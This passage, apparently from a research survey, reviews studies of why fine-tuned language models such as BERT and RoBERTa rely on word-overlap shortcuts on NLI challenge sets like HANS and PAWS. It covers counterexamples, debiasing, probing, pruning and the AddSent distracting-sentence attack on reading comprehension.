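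Tu and colleagues suspected that pre-trained models do better because they learn more from counterexamples, here non-entailed pairs in which the hypothesis shares most or all of its words with the premise. To test this, they removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those with the most overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, or about 25,000 pairs, most pre-trained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of pairs at random did little harm. The researchers concluded that pre-training helps models generalise from rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, but does not enable them to handle patterns missing from it.

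The experiment supports that conclusion, but it changed more than the number of close counterexamples. Tu and colleagues count only 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so most of the 25,000 removed pairs had only partial overlap. Removing them made high overlap a more reliable sign of entailment, and this stronger shortcut may have caused some of the drop in performance.

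The count of 727 is also much higher than the 261 that McCoy and colleagues reported when they introduced HANS. Most of the difference comes from hypotheses that rearrange the premise's words or skip some of them, which number about 618 in the larger count and 189 in the smaller. Hypotheses that copy an unbroken run of words number 109 and 72, respectively.

The counts probably differ because each group's program matched words differently. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) reports 782 such pairs in a subset of 66,000 MNLI examples, which would be impossible if the same rule gave 727 for the whole training set. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (Rajič, Stresec and colleagues, 2022) reports about 250. Different treatment of capitals, punctuation or neutral pairs could explain the gaps, but the papers do not describe their matching rules in enough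 detail to tell. By any of the three counts for the whole of MNLI, the closest counterexamples make up less than 0.2% of it.

Adding examples to the fine-tuning data also has a large effect. When Rajič and colleagues mixed 100 HANS-style examples into MNLI, BERT-base's average accuracy on HANS rose from 52.2% to 60.8%, and with 1,000 it reached 94.2%. Accuracy on MNLI changed by at most 0.3 points. The 1,000 examples were only about 0.25% of the training set, but they came from the same templates as the test.

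A shortage of counterexamples does not explain why models adopt the heuristic. Rajaee and colleagues placed a masked word between the two sentences of each NLI pair and took BERT-base's prediction of "yes", "maybe" or "no" for that word as the label. Without fine-tuning, the model got 57.5% of entailed and 53.1% of non-entailed HANS examples right. After fine-tuning in a 32-example setting, it got 98.3% and 3.3% right.

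A random sample that small would contain at most about one pair with full overlap. BERT therefore probably learned a looser association between similar sentences and entailment, and applied it to HANS. If so, counterexamples matter because they correct this tendency. Balancing the small training sets by amount of overlap helped only somewhat and unevenly, with 16% accuracy on non-entailed examples at the largest setting. The result before fine-tuning is weaker evidence that pre-training leaves no bias, because that model could hardly do the task, scoring only 42% on MNLI.

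### Longer fine-tuning and harder patterns

BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levels off after about three epochs, but Tu and colleagues found that its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. They traced the difference to non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on similar development pairs levelled off around epoch ten, compared with epoch five for all pairs.

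A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1% of the training pairs are counterexamples with a loss of 2, and the rest have a loss of 0.3. The counterexamples account for 0.02 of the average loss of 0.317, or 6%. Later, when the loss has fallen to 0.01 on ordinary pairs and 1.5 on counterexamples, the counterexamples account for 60%. Late training therefore mainly reduces the loss on counterexamples, while accuracy on the ordinary development set barely changes.

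Stopping early can hide this improvement. Rajič and colleagues got their 52.2% on HANS by keeping the version of BERT-base with the lowest validation loss. Without early stopping, the same model reached 64.8%.

Longer training does not always help. Rajaee and colleagues compared three epochs with 20 and found only a small gain for BERT-base (63.9% to 65.8%) and none for RoBERTa-base (73.3% to 73.0%). Their BERT-base had already scored higher after three epochs than Tu and colleagues' did after 20. Extra epochs may help mainly when a model has learned little from the counterexamples in the first few epochs, and how much it learns by then seems to depend on other details of training.

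Longer training and more pre-training text helped much less on PAWS. The Quora data has 247 counterexamples, pairs of questions that use exactly the same words but are not paraphrases. Tu and colleagues suspected that models need more of them to do well on PAWS, and tested this by fine-tuning models on 11,990 examples from each challenge set. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with the full training set.

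PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, against 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar. They were made by swapping words in real questions and then checked by people, while HANS sentences were built from 30 templates. BERT and RoBERTa did worse on PAWS as the sentences got longer and more complex. So a few hundred counterexamples may be enough to teach a model a distinction in the simple sentences of HANS, but too few to teach it the same kind of distinction in ordinary writing.

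### Differences between training runs

Two copies of a model can perform differently on a challenge set even if their training data and settings are identical. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples.

All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. On HANS, their accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. When the premise contained a prepositional phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

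Some failures hardly varied between runs. No run got more than 4% of the passives with reversed roles right, or more than 14% of the non-entailed subsequence examples, so a single run was enough to show that BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI fails on these. The 0% on swaps in the original HANS paper was closer to an unlucky run. Chien and Kalita's 73% on the same template is higher than the score of any of the 100 runs, so their training procedure probably also differed in some other way.

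The researchers suggest that many different sets of weights fit MNLI about equally well and that training finds one of them by chance. Most of MNLI does not distinguish between these sets, so the copies behave similarly on MNLI but differently on HANS. All 100 copies started from the same pre-trained BERT, and the researchers expect more variation if the pre-training is also repeated.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found similar instability in other models and test sets. They trained each model ten times, using SNLI and MNLI together for NLI, and explained the variation with a formula. Let C_i be 1 if a model gets example i right and 0 otherwise, and let N be the number of examples. Across training runs, the variance of accuracy is

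Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(C_i) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(C_i, C_j), with the second sum over all pairs i < j.

The first term comes from examples that change independently, and the second from examples that tend to change together. Suppose a test has 10,000 examples and a model gets each right in half of all runs. The standard deviation of accuracy is 0.5 points if the examples change independently and 50 points if they all change together.

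For BERT-base on HANS, the standard deviation was 1.51 points, but it would have been only 0.10 if results on different examples were uncorrelated. On MNLI, the figures were 0.24 and 0.18. HANS examples from the same template are so alike that a model tends to get them right or wrong together, so the 30,000 examples provide far less evidence than 30,000 independent ones would. Scores varied less on test sets drawn from real text than on those generated by rules.

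These standard deviations give a rough estimate of how far apart the scores of two single runs can be by chance. If both models have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2·σ. The last column of the table gives twice that value, and chance alone would rarely produce a larger gap. The figures are for BERT-base, and the row for swaps uses the 100 runs described above.

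| Test | Average, % | Standard deviation | Gap needed between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 84.7 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| HANS | 62.3 | 1.51 | 4.3 |
| Stress test, added words that lower overlap | 59.6 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| Stress test, numbers | 39.0 | 3.76 | 10.6 |
| HANS, subject-object swaps | 19 | 17 | 48 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 87.2 | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| SQuAD with an added distracting sentence (F1) | 63.7 | 0.57 | 1.6 |

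By this guide, single runs can rank models on MNLI or SQuAD to within a point. They can also show the large gap between BERT-base and RoBERTa-large on HANS, but they show almost nothing about which model handles swaps better. In Aspillaga and colleagues' comparison, the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa scored between 57% and 60% on the negation stress test. Zhou and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.6 to 3.3 points for these models on that test, so the scores do not establish how the models rank.

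Choosing the version of a model that scores best on ordinary data does not solve the problem. During training, accuracies on SNLI and the two parts of MNLI correlated closely with one another, but only weakly with accuracy on many of the challenge sets. Zhou and colleagues therefore used 80% of each challenge set to choose versions and tested them on the rest. BERT-base's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on the number test, but the variation between runs did not consistently shrink. Selecting on a challenge set also makes it part of the training procedure, which weakens it as a test of unfamiliar examples.

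### Training against a biased model

Many proposed remedies give more weight to examples that a shortcut gets wrong. One approach, called product of experts, uses a second model that is too weak to learn much beyond shortcuts. Rajaee and colleagues used TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT. During training, they combined its probabilities p_w with the main model's probabilities p_m:

y = softmax(log p_w + log p_m).

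This method multiplies the weak and main models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the weak model gives 0.9 to entailment and 0.05 to each other label, while the main model gives 0.4 to entailment and 0.3 to each other label. The combined probability of entailment is 0.36 / 0.39, or 0.92. If the right label is entailment, the loss is only 0.08, compared with 0.92 for the main model alone, so the main model learns little from an example that the weak model already predicts correctly. If the right label is neutral, the loss is 3.26 instead of 1.20, so the main model learns more. In testing, the main model makes predictions without the weak model.

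Another approach is to fine-tune the model a second time. Rajaee and colleagues first trained a simple network that ignores word order, and picked out the 66,000 MNLI pairs that it never learned or learned and then forgot. They then fine-tuned an already trained encoder on these "forgettable" pairs for a few more epochs. The table compares both methods with ordinary fine-tuning. WANLI is an NLI dataset that GPT-3 wrote and crowd workers reviewed.

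| Model and training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 84.2 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 56.9 |
| BERT-base, forgettable pairs | 82.7 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 59.0 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 80.0 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 71.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 87.2 | 98.5 | 48.2 | 59.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, forgettable pairs | 85.6 | 88.1 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, product of experts | 84.6 | 79.3 | 71.4 | 73.4 |

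Product of experts more than doubled BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS examples, but much of that gain came from predicting "non-entailment" more often. Accuracy on entailed examples fell by 27 points, so BERT's overall HANS score rose by only three. Its MNLI score also fell by 4.2 points. Using the forgettable pairs worked better, raising BERT's overall HANS score by ten points and lowering its MNLI score by 1.5.

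The gains of about 14 points on WANLI from product of experts are tentative evidence that the benefit carries over to other data. BERT scored 58.0% on WANLI before any fine-tuning, slightly more than after ordinary training on MNLI. WANLI scores may therefore depend more on how often a model answers "entailment" than on how well it has learned the task.

Rajaee and colleagues also used the second round of fine-tuning to test the counterexample explanation, by removing the 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap from the forgettable set. BERT's overall HANS accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 71.7%, and RoBERTa's did not fall. They concluded that counterexamples are not the main reason the method works, contrary to what Tu and colleagues' experiment suggests.

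The two results conflict less than they seem to. Rajaee and colleagues had already trained their models on all the counterexamples in the first round. Accuracy on non-entailed examples also fell, by 5.6 points for BERT and 3.6 for RoBERTa, although BERT kept about four fifths of its gain. The other forgettable pairs evidently help too, perhaps because they also weaken the association between similarity and entailment.

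A weak model can also supply weights for individual examples. In a method called debiased focal loss, the loss on an example is

loss = −(1 − b)^γ log p,

where p is the main model's probability for the correct label, b is the weak model's, and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 2, an example to which the weak model gives 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual loss, and one to which it gives 0.1 keeps 81%.

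Rajič and colleagues tested plain focal loss, which needs no second model because it replaces b with the main model's own p. With γ = 5, BERT-base's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 59.5% on HANS but fell from 83.8% to 82.7% on MNLI. Accuracy also fell by 1.7 points on the "hard" MNLI examples, which a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, so the benefit did not extend to this other shortcut. Without early stopping, most of the gain on HANS disappeared, with accuracies of 64.8% for ordinary loss and 65.2% for focal loss. Rajič and colleagues recommend methods with a second model over plain focal loss.

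Focal loss hurt performance when the training data contained enough counterexamples. With 1,000 added HANS-style examples, BERT reached 94.2% using ordinary loss but 67.6% using focal loss with γ = 5.

### A shortcut in the opposite direction

Debiasing methods may correct only the shortcut their designers had in mind. To check this, Rajaee and colleagues sorted SNLI pairs by word overlap and used them to test models trained on MNLI. When every word of the hypothesis occurred in the premise, BERT-base got 99.7% of entailed pairs right but only 13.3% of non-entailed ones. When overlap was between 80% and 100%, it got 92.9% and 83.0% right, so the severe failure on which HANS is based affects only a narrow class of pairs.

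At low overlap, the models tended to make the opposite error and miss entailments. For example, the premise "A couple sits in the grass" entails the hypothesis "People are outside", although they share no words. When some but less than 20% of the hypothesis's words occurred in the premise, BERT recognised 55.5% of entailments and 96.7% of non-entailments. RoBERTa-base recognised more of the entailments, at 68.6%, but showed the same imbalance.

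Longer training, training on forgettable pairs and product of experts all left this opposite shortcut roughly unchanged. Some entailments with low overlap may just be hard, and the researchers warn that SNLI has noisy labels, especially in its rarer groups. Still, the result shows that a model can score better on HANS without improving on another error related to the same feature.

### Training on several tasks

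In multi-task learning, a model trains on several datasets at once. The datasets share the encoder, but each has its own output layer, and training lowers the sum

loss = Σ w_d L_d,

where L_d is the average loss on dataset d and w_d is its weight. Tu and colleagues set all the weights to 1. To improve results on HANS, they trained on MNLI together with SNLI, the Quora pairs and PAWS.

BERT-base's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.5% to 68.2%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by 0.8 points. Nearly all the improvement was on the lexical overlap part of HANS, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. The subsequence part gained only 0.4 points. This fits the counterexample explanation, because 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI are of the lexical overlap type. RoBERTa-base did not improve on HANS and lost a point on MNLI, perhaps because it had already learned well from the available counterexamples.

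Accuracy improved more on PAWS, rising from 36.1% to 45.9% for BERT-base and from 42.6% to 51.7% for RoBERTa-base when MNLI, SNLI and HANS were added to the training data. Accuracy on ordinary Quora data also rose slightly. Leaving out MNLI lowered BERT's PAWS accuracy by 3.6 points, while leaving out HANS lowered it by only 0.6, so the added challenge set contributed little to the gain.

Tu and colleagues then removed 228 counterexamples from the roughly 364,000 Quora pairs. BERT's accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to its score without the extra tasks, while removing 228 random pairs left it at 44.3%. This is stronger evidence for the importance of counterexamples than the removal of 25,000 MNLI pairs, because it left the training data almost unchanged. It also suggests that multi-task learning, which can help a model learn from rare counterexamples, does little if the target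 dataset has none.

### Writing counterexamples on purpose

If a dataset lacks counterexamples, people can write them. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton proposed counterfactually augmented data. People edit an existing example just enough to change its label, and a model trains on both versions. If the same hypothesis occurs once as an entailment and once as a contradiction, its wording no longer predicts the label. The method resembles Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, but uses the edited examples for training as well as testing. Such editing is slow, with Gardner and colleagues' experts usually needing one to three minutes per example, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand.

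In December 2025, Román Jaimes used large language models for the editing. The first step was to find two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses that give the label away, using the score

score(w, l) = log(count(w, l)) × log(P(l | w) / P(l)),

where count(w, l) is the number of times phrase w occurs with label l. The logarithm of the count keeps very common phrases from dominating the list. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions, and scores 8.26. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, but only 42% of these uses are in contradictions, so it scores only about 2.2.

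GPT-5 mini then rewrote the premises of pairs containing these phrases, changing as little as possible, and left the hypotheses unchanged. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it edited the premise to put two boys on a trampoline indoors, which turned an entailment into a contradiction. An edited example stayed in the data only if two language models both approved it. This produced 14,631 edited examples to go with the same number of originals.

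Román Jaimes fine-tuned an ELECTRA-small model, already trained on SNLI, on these examples in two ways. The first used only the originals and their edited versions. The second, called dynamic balanced sampling, added an equal number of randomly chosen SNLI examples and drew a new sample for each epoch. As with contrast sets, an original and its edited version count as consistent only if the model labels both correctly.

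| Training of ELECTRA-small | SNLI accuracy, % | Accuracy on edited set, % | Consistency, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Then originals and edited versions | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Then the same with balanced sampling | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Mixing in ordinary pairs reduced the drop on SNLI from 5.3 points to 1.0 without reducing the gain. Román Jaimes attributes the larger drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network has already learned. A change in the mix of labels could also have contributed. The edited examples are never neutral, so only a sixth of the pairs in the combined set are neutral, compared with a third in SNLI. The experiment did not test a fixed sample of SNLI pairs, so it cannot show whether drawing a new sample for each epoch matters.

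The 17.5-point gain in consistency is large, but it was measured on shortcuts the training data targeted. The 468 original pairs in the test set were chosen for the same kind of telltale phrases and edited by the same pipeline. The model could have improved partly by learning that neutral is a rarer answer or by getting used to GPT-5 mini's edits. Román Jaimes did not test the model on HANS or another dataset, so it is unknown whether removing clues from the hypothesis also reduces a model's reliance on word overlap.

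## Studies of what fine-tuning changes inside the model

If a model predicts that "The judge called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the judge", it may lack information about who did what to whom, or it may have that information but base its answer on something else, such as the words the sentences share. Test scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have examined the vectors, weights and components of fine-tuned models.

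### Probing before and after fine-tuning

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's vectors while keeping the model fixed. If it can label the subject of each verb, the vectors contain information about subjects. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) compared probes of BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on MNLI and SQuAD 1.1. The table gives the probes' F1 scores. The last column is for a BERT with random weights.

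| Information probed | Pre-trained | After MNLI | After SQuAD | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.0 | 83.9 |
| Phrase types | 84.4 | 82.2 | 84.4 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical relations | 95.5 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 77.3 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.9 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 77.8 |
| Which words refer to the same thing | 95.7 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 89.6 |

Rejecting the example about the judge and the lawyer requires information about who did what to whom. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the probe for this information scored only 0.4 points lower, which is within the variation between fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning therefore did not erase the information, so something else must explain why BERT fails on such pairs in HANS.

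A high probe score means little by itself. The last column shows that a probe can score 77.8 on the vectors of an untrained network, so part of every score comes from what the probe learns. A probe also cannot show whether the rest of the model uses the information it finds.

Results for reading comprehension are similar. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD and two other question-answering datasets. Fine-tuning barely changed how well probes identified types of named entities, words with the same referent, and relations between entities.

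Some studies found that probe scores rose after fine-tuning, but the gains may not reflect new knowledge. Mosbach's *Analyzing Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) describes large gains for probes that read only the vector at the opening marker, which BERT uses for classification. The gains almost disappeared when the probes read the average of all the tokens' vectors instead, so fine-tuning had probably gathered existing information at the marker. Mosbach concludes that no simple causal link connects the linguistic information in a model to its performance on a task.

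### Which layers change most

To find where fine-tuning changes BERT, Merchant and colleagues ran the same 5,000 tokens through the original and fine-tuned models. For each layer, they calculated how similar each token's vector was to every other token's, then correlated the two models' sets of similarities. A high correlation means that fine-tuning largely preserved the pattern of similarities in that layer.

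Fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD mainly changed the top few of the 12 layers, while grammatical parsing changed the model from about the fifth layer upwards. Mosbach also found the largest changes in the upper layers of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a related encoder. The vectors of sentences unlike the fine-tuning data changed less and stayed close to those of the original BERT.

*Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much each word contributed to the result at each layer. BERT's early layers mostly related the question to the passage, while later layers used context to refine the answer. On "how many" questions, the later layers gave weight to other numbers in the passage, yet BERT still answered correctly. Weight on a distracting word therefore does not prove that the model was misled.

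### How easily a model can extract a feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, try to explain why a model may leave useful information unused. They propose that which feature a fine-tuned model uses depends on how easily it can extract each feature after pre-training and how strongly the fine-tuning data favour one feature over the other.

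Their setting has a target feature t, which always predicts the label, and a spurious feature s, which usually occurs with it. The evidence against the shortcut is the share of training examples that have s without t:

s-only rate = (examples with s but not t) / (all training examples).

These examples are the counterexamples of the previous section. Lovering and colleagues measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), which is the online codelength described earlier for a classifier trained to detect the feature. An easily extracted feature has a short code. The relative extractability of the target is

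MDL(s) / MDL(t),

so a value below 1 means that the shortcut is easier to extract.

Suppose the task is to recognise grammatical uses of "ever". "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. The shortcut feature is a negation word anywhere in the sentence, while the valid feature is a negation that applies to "ever". The following numbers are invented and assume 1,000 labelled sentences for each feature.

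- The first 100 labels cost one bit each for either feature, or 100 bits.
- For the shortcut, the classifier then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. The other 900 labels cost about 13 bits, for a total of 113.
- For the valid feature, it gives correct labels a probability of 0.6 on the next 400 sentences and 0.9 on the last 500. These cost about 295 and 76 bits, for a total of 471.

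The relative extractability is 113/471, or 0.24. The classifier eventually detects both features well, but it learns the shortcut much sooner. If only two of 2,000 fine-tuning sentences contradict the shortcut, it gives the right label for 99.9% of the sentences, and learning the valid feature would reduce the loss only slightly. If 400 contradict it, the shortcut fails on a fifth of the data, and learning the valid feature would reduce the loss much more.

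Lovering and colleagues first tested the idea on a small recurrent network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network stopped using the shortcut at an s-only rate of 0.1%. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

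They then fine-tuned several pre-trained models on 20 artificial datasets about English grammar. For each dataset, they found the lowest s-only rate at which the model's F1 exceeded 0.99. The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the required rate was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 learned the target even without counterexamples.

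The correlations are strong, but the two measurements overlap. The researchers measured the target feature's extractability in these datasets by training the whole model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut. A model fine-tuned on counterexamples has to learn the same distinction. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary probes, which leave the model fixed, than the paper's discussion of probing suggests.

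Lovering and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by first training a model on another task that makes the feature easier to extract. Another test would be to change what the model learns in pre-training. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes experiments that do this by varying how many of a task's features also occur in pre-training, from none to all.

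The account fits the results on HANS. The shortcut is favoured both because word overlap is easy to detect and because MNLI has few close counterexamples. Adding counterexamples changes the second factor without teaching BERT any new grammar, which may be why a modest number helps so much.

### How much pre-training favours grammar

More pre-training can shift a model's preference from surface features to grammatical ones. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature predict the training labels equally well. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and "the" before "a". Each test sentence has only one of the two features, so the model's answers show which one it learned.

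The researchers scored each fine-tuned model by the correlation between its answers and the grammatical rule. A score of 1 means the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always followed the surface feature. They also checked that each model could learn either feature when the training data left no ambiguity, and excluded cases where it could not.

They used the same range of RoBERTa models as Zhang and colleagues, pre-trained on anywhere from 1 million words to the roughly 30 billion used for the public RoBERTa-base. Most of the models could learn most of the features separately, although those pre-trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four grammatical features. With ambiguous data, the models pre-trained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed surface features. Only RoBERTa-base followed grammatical features with some regularity, and even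 it often followed the surface feature instead.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced up to 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples. Models pre-trained on 1 billion words began to favour grammar with between 10 and 30 counterexamples, and those pre-trained on 10 or 100 million words with between 30 and 100. Models pre-trained on 1 million words never fully switched. When the choice was between irregular past-tense verbs and capitalised words, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples, while the models pre-trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

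The results also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but capitalisation had a strong influence. Pre-training therefore does not produce a single general preference for grammar.

The amount of text needed is uncertain, because the study tested nothing between 1 billion and 30 billion words, and RoBERTa-base was also trained on different kinds of text. A model that prefers grammar in these simple tasks may still fail on HANS, where RoBERTa makes many errors. Warstadt and colleagues point out that inference combines grammar with word meanings and world knowledge, which may take more text to learn.

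Later training can also change the preference. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put similarly ambiguous examples in the prompts of two GPT-3 models. On MNLI, the original model tended to use shallow features such as word overlap, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to use entailment. The instruction training may have included similar tasks, so the change may not reflect a general preference for meaning.

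### Straight lines between fine-tuned models

McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT scored alike on MNLI but differently on HANS. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether the copies had found separate solutions or variations of the same one. A model's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and the points on the straight line between models A and B are weighted averages of the two:

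θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α from 0 to 1.

Each point on the line is a working model that the researchers can test. If two models each have an MNLI loss of 0.45 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.60, there is a barrier of 0.15. Juneja and colleagues tested models at every tenth of each line on a sample of 512 examples. They used the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two copies as the distance between those copies, then sorted the copies into clusters by distance.

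The copies formed two clusters, with low barriers inside each cluster and higher ones between them. The 12 copies in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap examples, compared with 30.1% for the larger cluster. The clusters' MNLI accuracies were 83.9% and 84.4%.

Copies in the larger cluster tended to do worse on the constituent part of HANS, so they had not simply learned to avoid shortcuts. The constituent shortcut requires a model to recognise complete phrases and clauses, while the lexical overlap shortcut requires only a collection of words. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the larger cluster as aware of syntax and the smaller one as unaware of it.

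The half-point gap on MNLI complicates this interpretation because it is large compared with the variation within each cluster, so the clusters might partly reflect how well training went overall. However, this is probably not the full explanation, since copies that did better on the constituent cases tended to do worse on MNLI.

More training may not move a model into the other cluster. In similar experiments on Quora question pairs, models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. A curved path can avoid the barriers and join models from different clusters with almost no change in MNLI loss. Models along that path do poorly on the lexical overlap examples, so low MNLI loss is compatible with many solutions that use the shortcut.

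Whether fine-tuning produces two separate clusters also depends on the model and training method. RoBERTa showed no clear clusters, although its barriers were about as high as BERT's. In BERT, training the output layer first and then the whole model largely removed the clusters.

### The heuristic core

A single fine-tuned model can also contain parts that behave differently. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) studied this by removing attention heads from BERT-base. Each head computes one set of weights for mixing information between tokens, and BERT-base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers.

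The researchers first fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and froze its weights. They then used a pruning program to search for a subnetwork whose predictions stayed close to the full model's. The program could remove attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, but it removed only heads. It replaced each removed head's output with its average over the training data. The researchers ran the search 12 times at each level of pruning, using different random seeds.

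When the target was to remove 50% of the components, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI. Their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on HANS pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" with "The actor ran". When the target was 70%, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MNLI but failed on almost all the non-entailed HANS examples studied. A model compressed this way could therefore score well on MNLI despite having lost much of its ability to resist shortcuts.

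The researchers found the same nine heads in every subnetwork at both levels. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that BERT contains separate subnetworks, some using shortcuts and some not, which compete during training. The overlap alone is weak evidence, since each search started from the same model and would keep any head that is important for MNLI. Better evidence is that the same nine heads were already in the subnetworks earlier in training, before BERT began to improve on HANS. As BERT improved, the number of components needed to match its HANS accuracy rose sharply, while the number needed for MNLI stayed about the same.

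Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them mainly link words that occur in both sentences, as a word-overlap shortcut requires. If these heads only supported the shortcut, removing them should improve accuracy on HANS. The table shows the full model's accuracy after the researchers removed individual heads or a group of three. The HANS columns cover only non-entailed examples.

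| Heads removed | MNLI | HANS, subject and object swapped | HANS, prepositional phrase | HANS, "if" clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 |
| One outside the core, average | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5 and the layer 3 and 4 heads above | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 |

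Removing one head in layer 4 halved accuracy on swaps but barely affected MNLI. Removing three heads almost eliminated the model's ability to reject swaps. The researchers conclude that BERT first learns simple features and later adds heads that build on them. This makes sense for swaps, because a model has to match the two mentions of "doctor" before it can detect that their roles differ. Deleting the overlap heads therefore does not fix the overlap shortcut. Removing the head in layer 10 instead raised accuracy on "if" clauses by eight points.

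Unlike probing, removing a head changes the network, so it can show that the head affects the model's answers. It does not show what information the head passes on, and the finding that four heads link repeated words is based only on their attention weights. The main experiments also used a single fine-tuned BERT, which scored 86.7% on swaps, while none of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies scored above 66%.

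Tests on other models partly supported these findings. RoBERTa-base had 11 shared heads, and removing them individually had similar but smaller effects. In GPT-2, heavier pruning raised average accuracy on "if" clauses from 26.9% to 33.9%, the opposite of the pattern in BERT. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may also have learned shortcuts for contradiction, and they warn that models with 7 billion or more weights may learn to generalise differently.

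## Automatic attacks that insert sentences or replace words

SQuAD's question writers tended to stay close to the passage's wording, so a model can often find the answer in the sentence most like the question. A program can exploit this shortcut by adding a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it, which misleads models that overlook the difference in meaning. Other programs replace words with near-synonyms to test whether the model changes its answer although the meaning is the same.

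### Adding a distracting sentence

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced AddSent, the best-known attack of this kind. In one SQuAD passage, Nikola Tesla's uncles pay for him to leave Gospić for Prague in January 1880, and the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" AddSent builds a distracting sentence in four steps.

1. It alters the question, so that a statement made from it won't conflict with the right answer. Names and numbers change to a nearby word in a space of word vectors, and other nouns and adjectives change to antonyms. Here "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and "1880" becomes "1881".
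2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list covering 26 types. For Prague, it picks Chicago.
3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or conflict with the right answer.

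The program adds each approved version to the end of the passage and keeps the one on which the model scores worst. In this example, the right answer is still Prague, but the model switched to Chicago.

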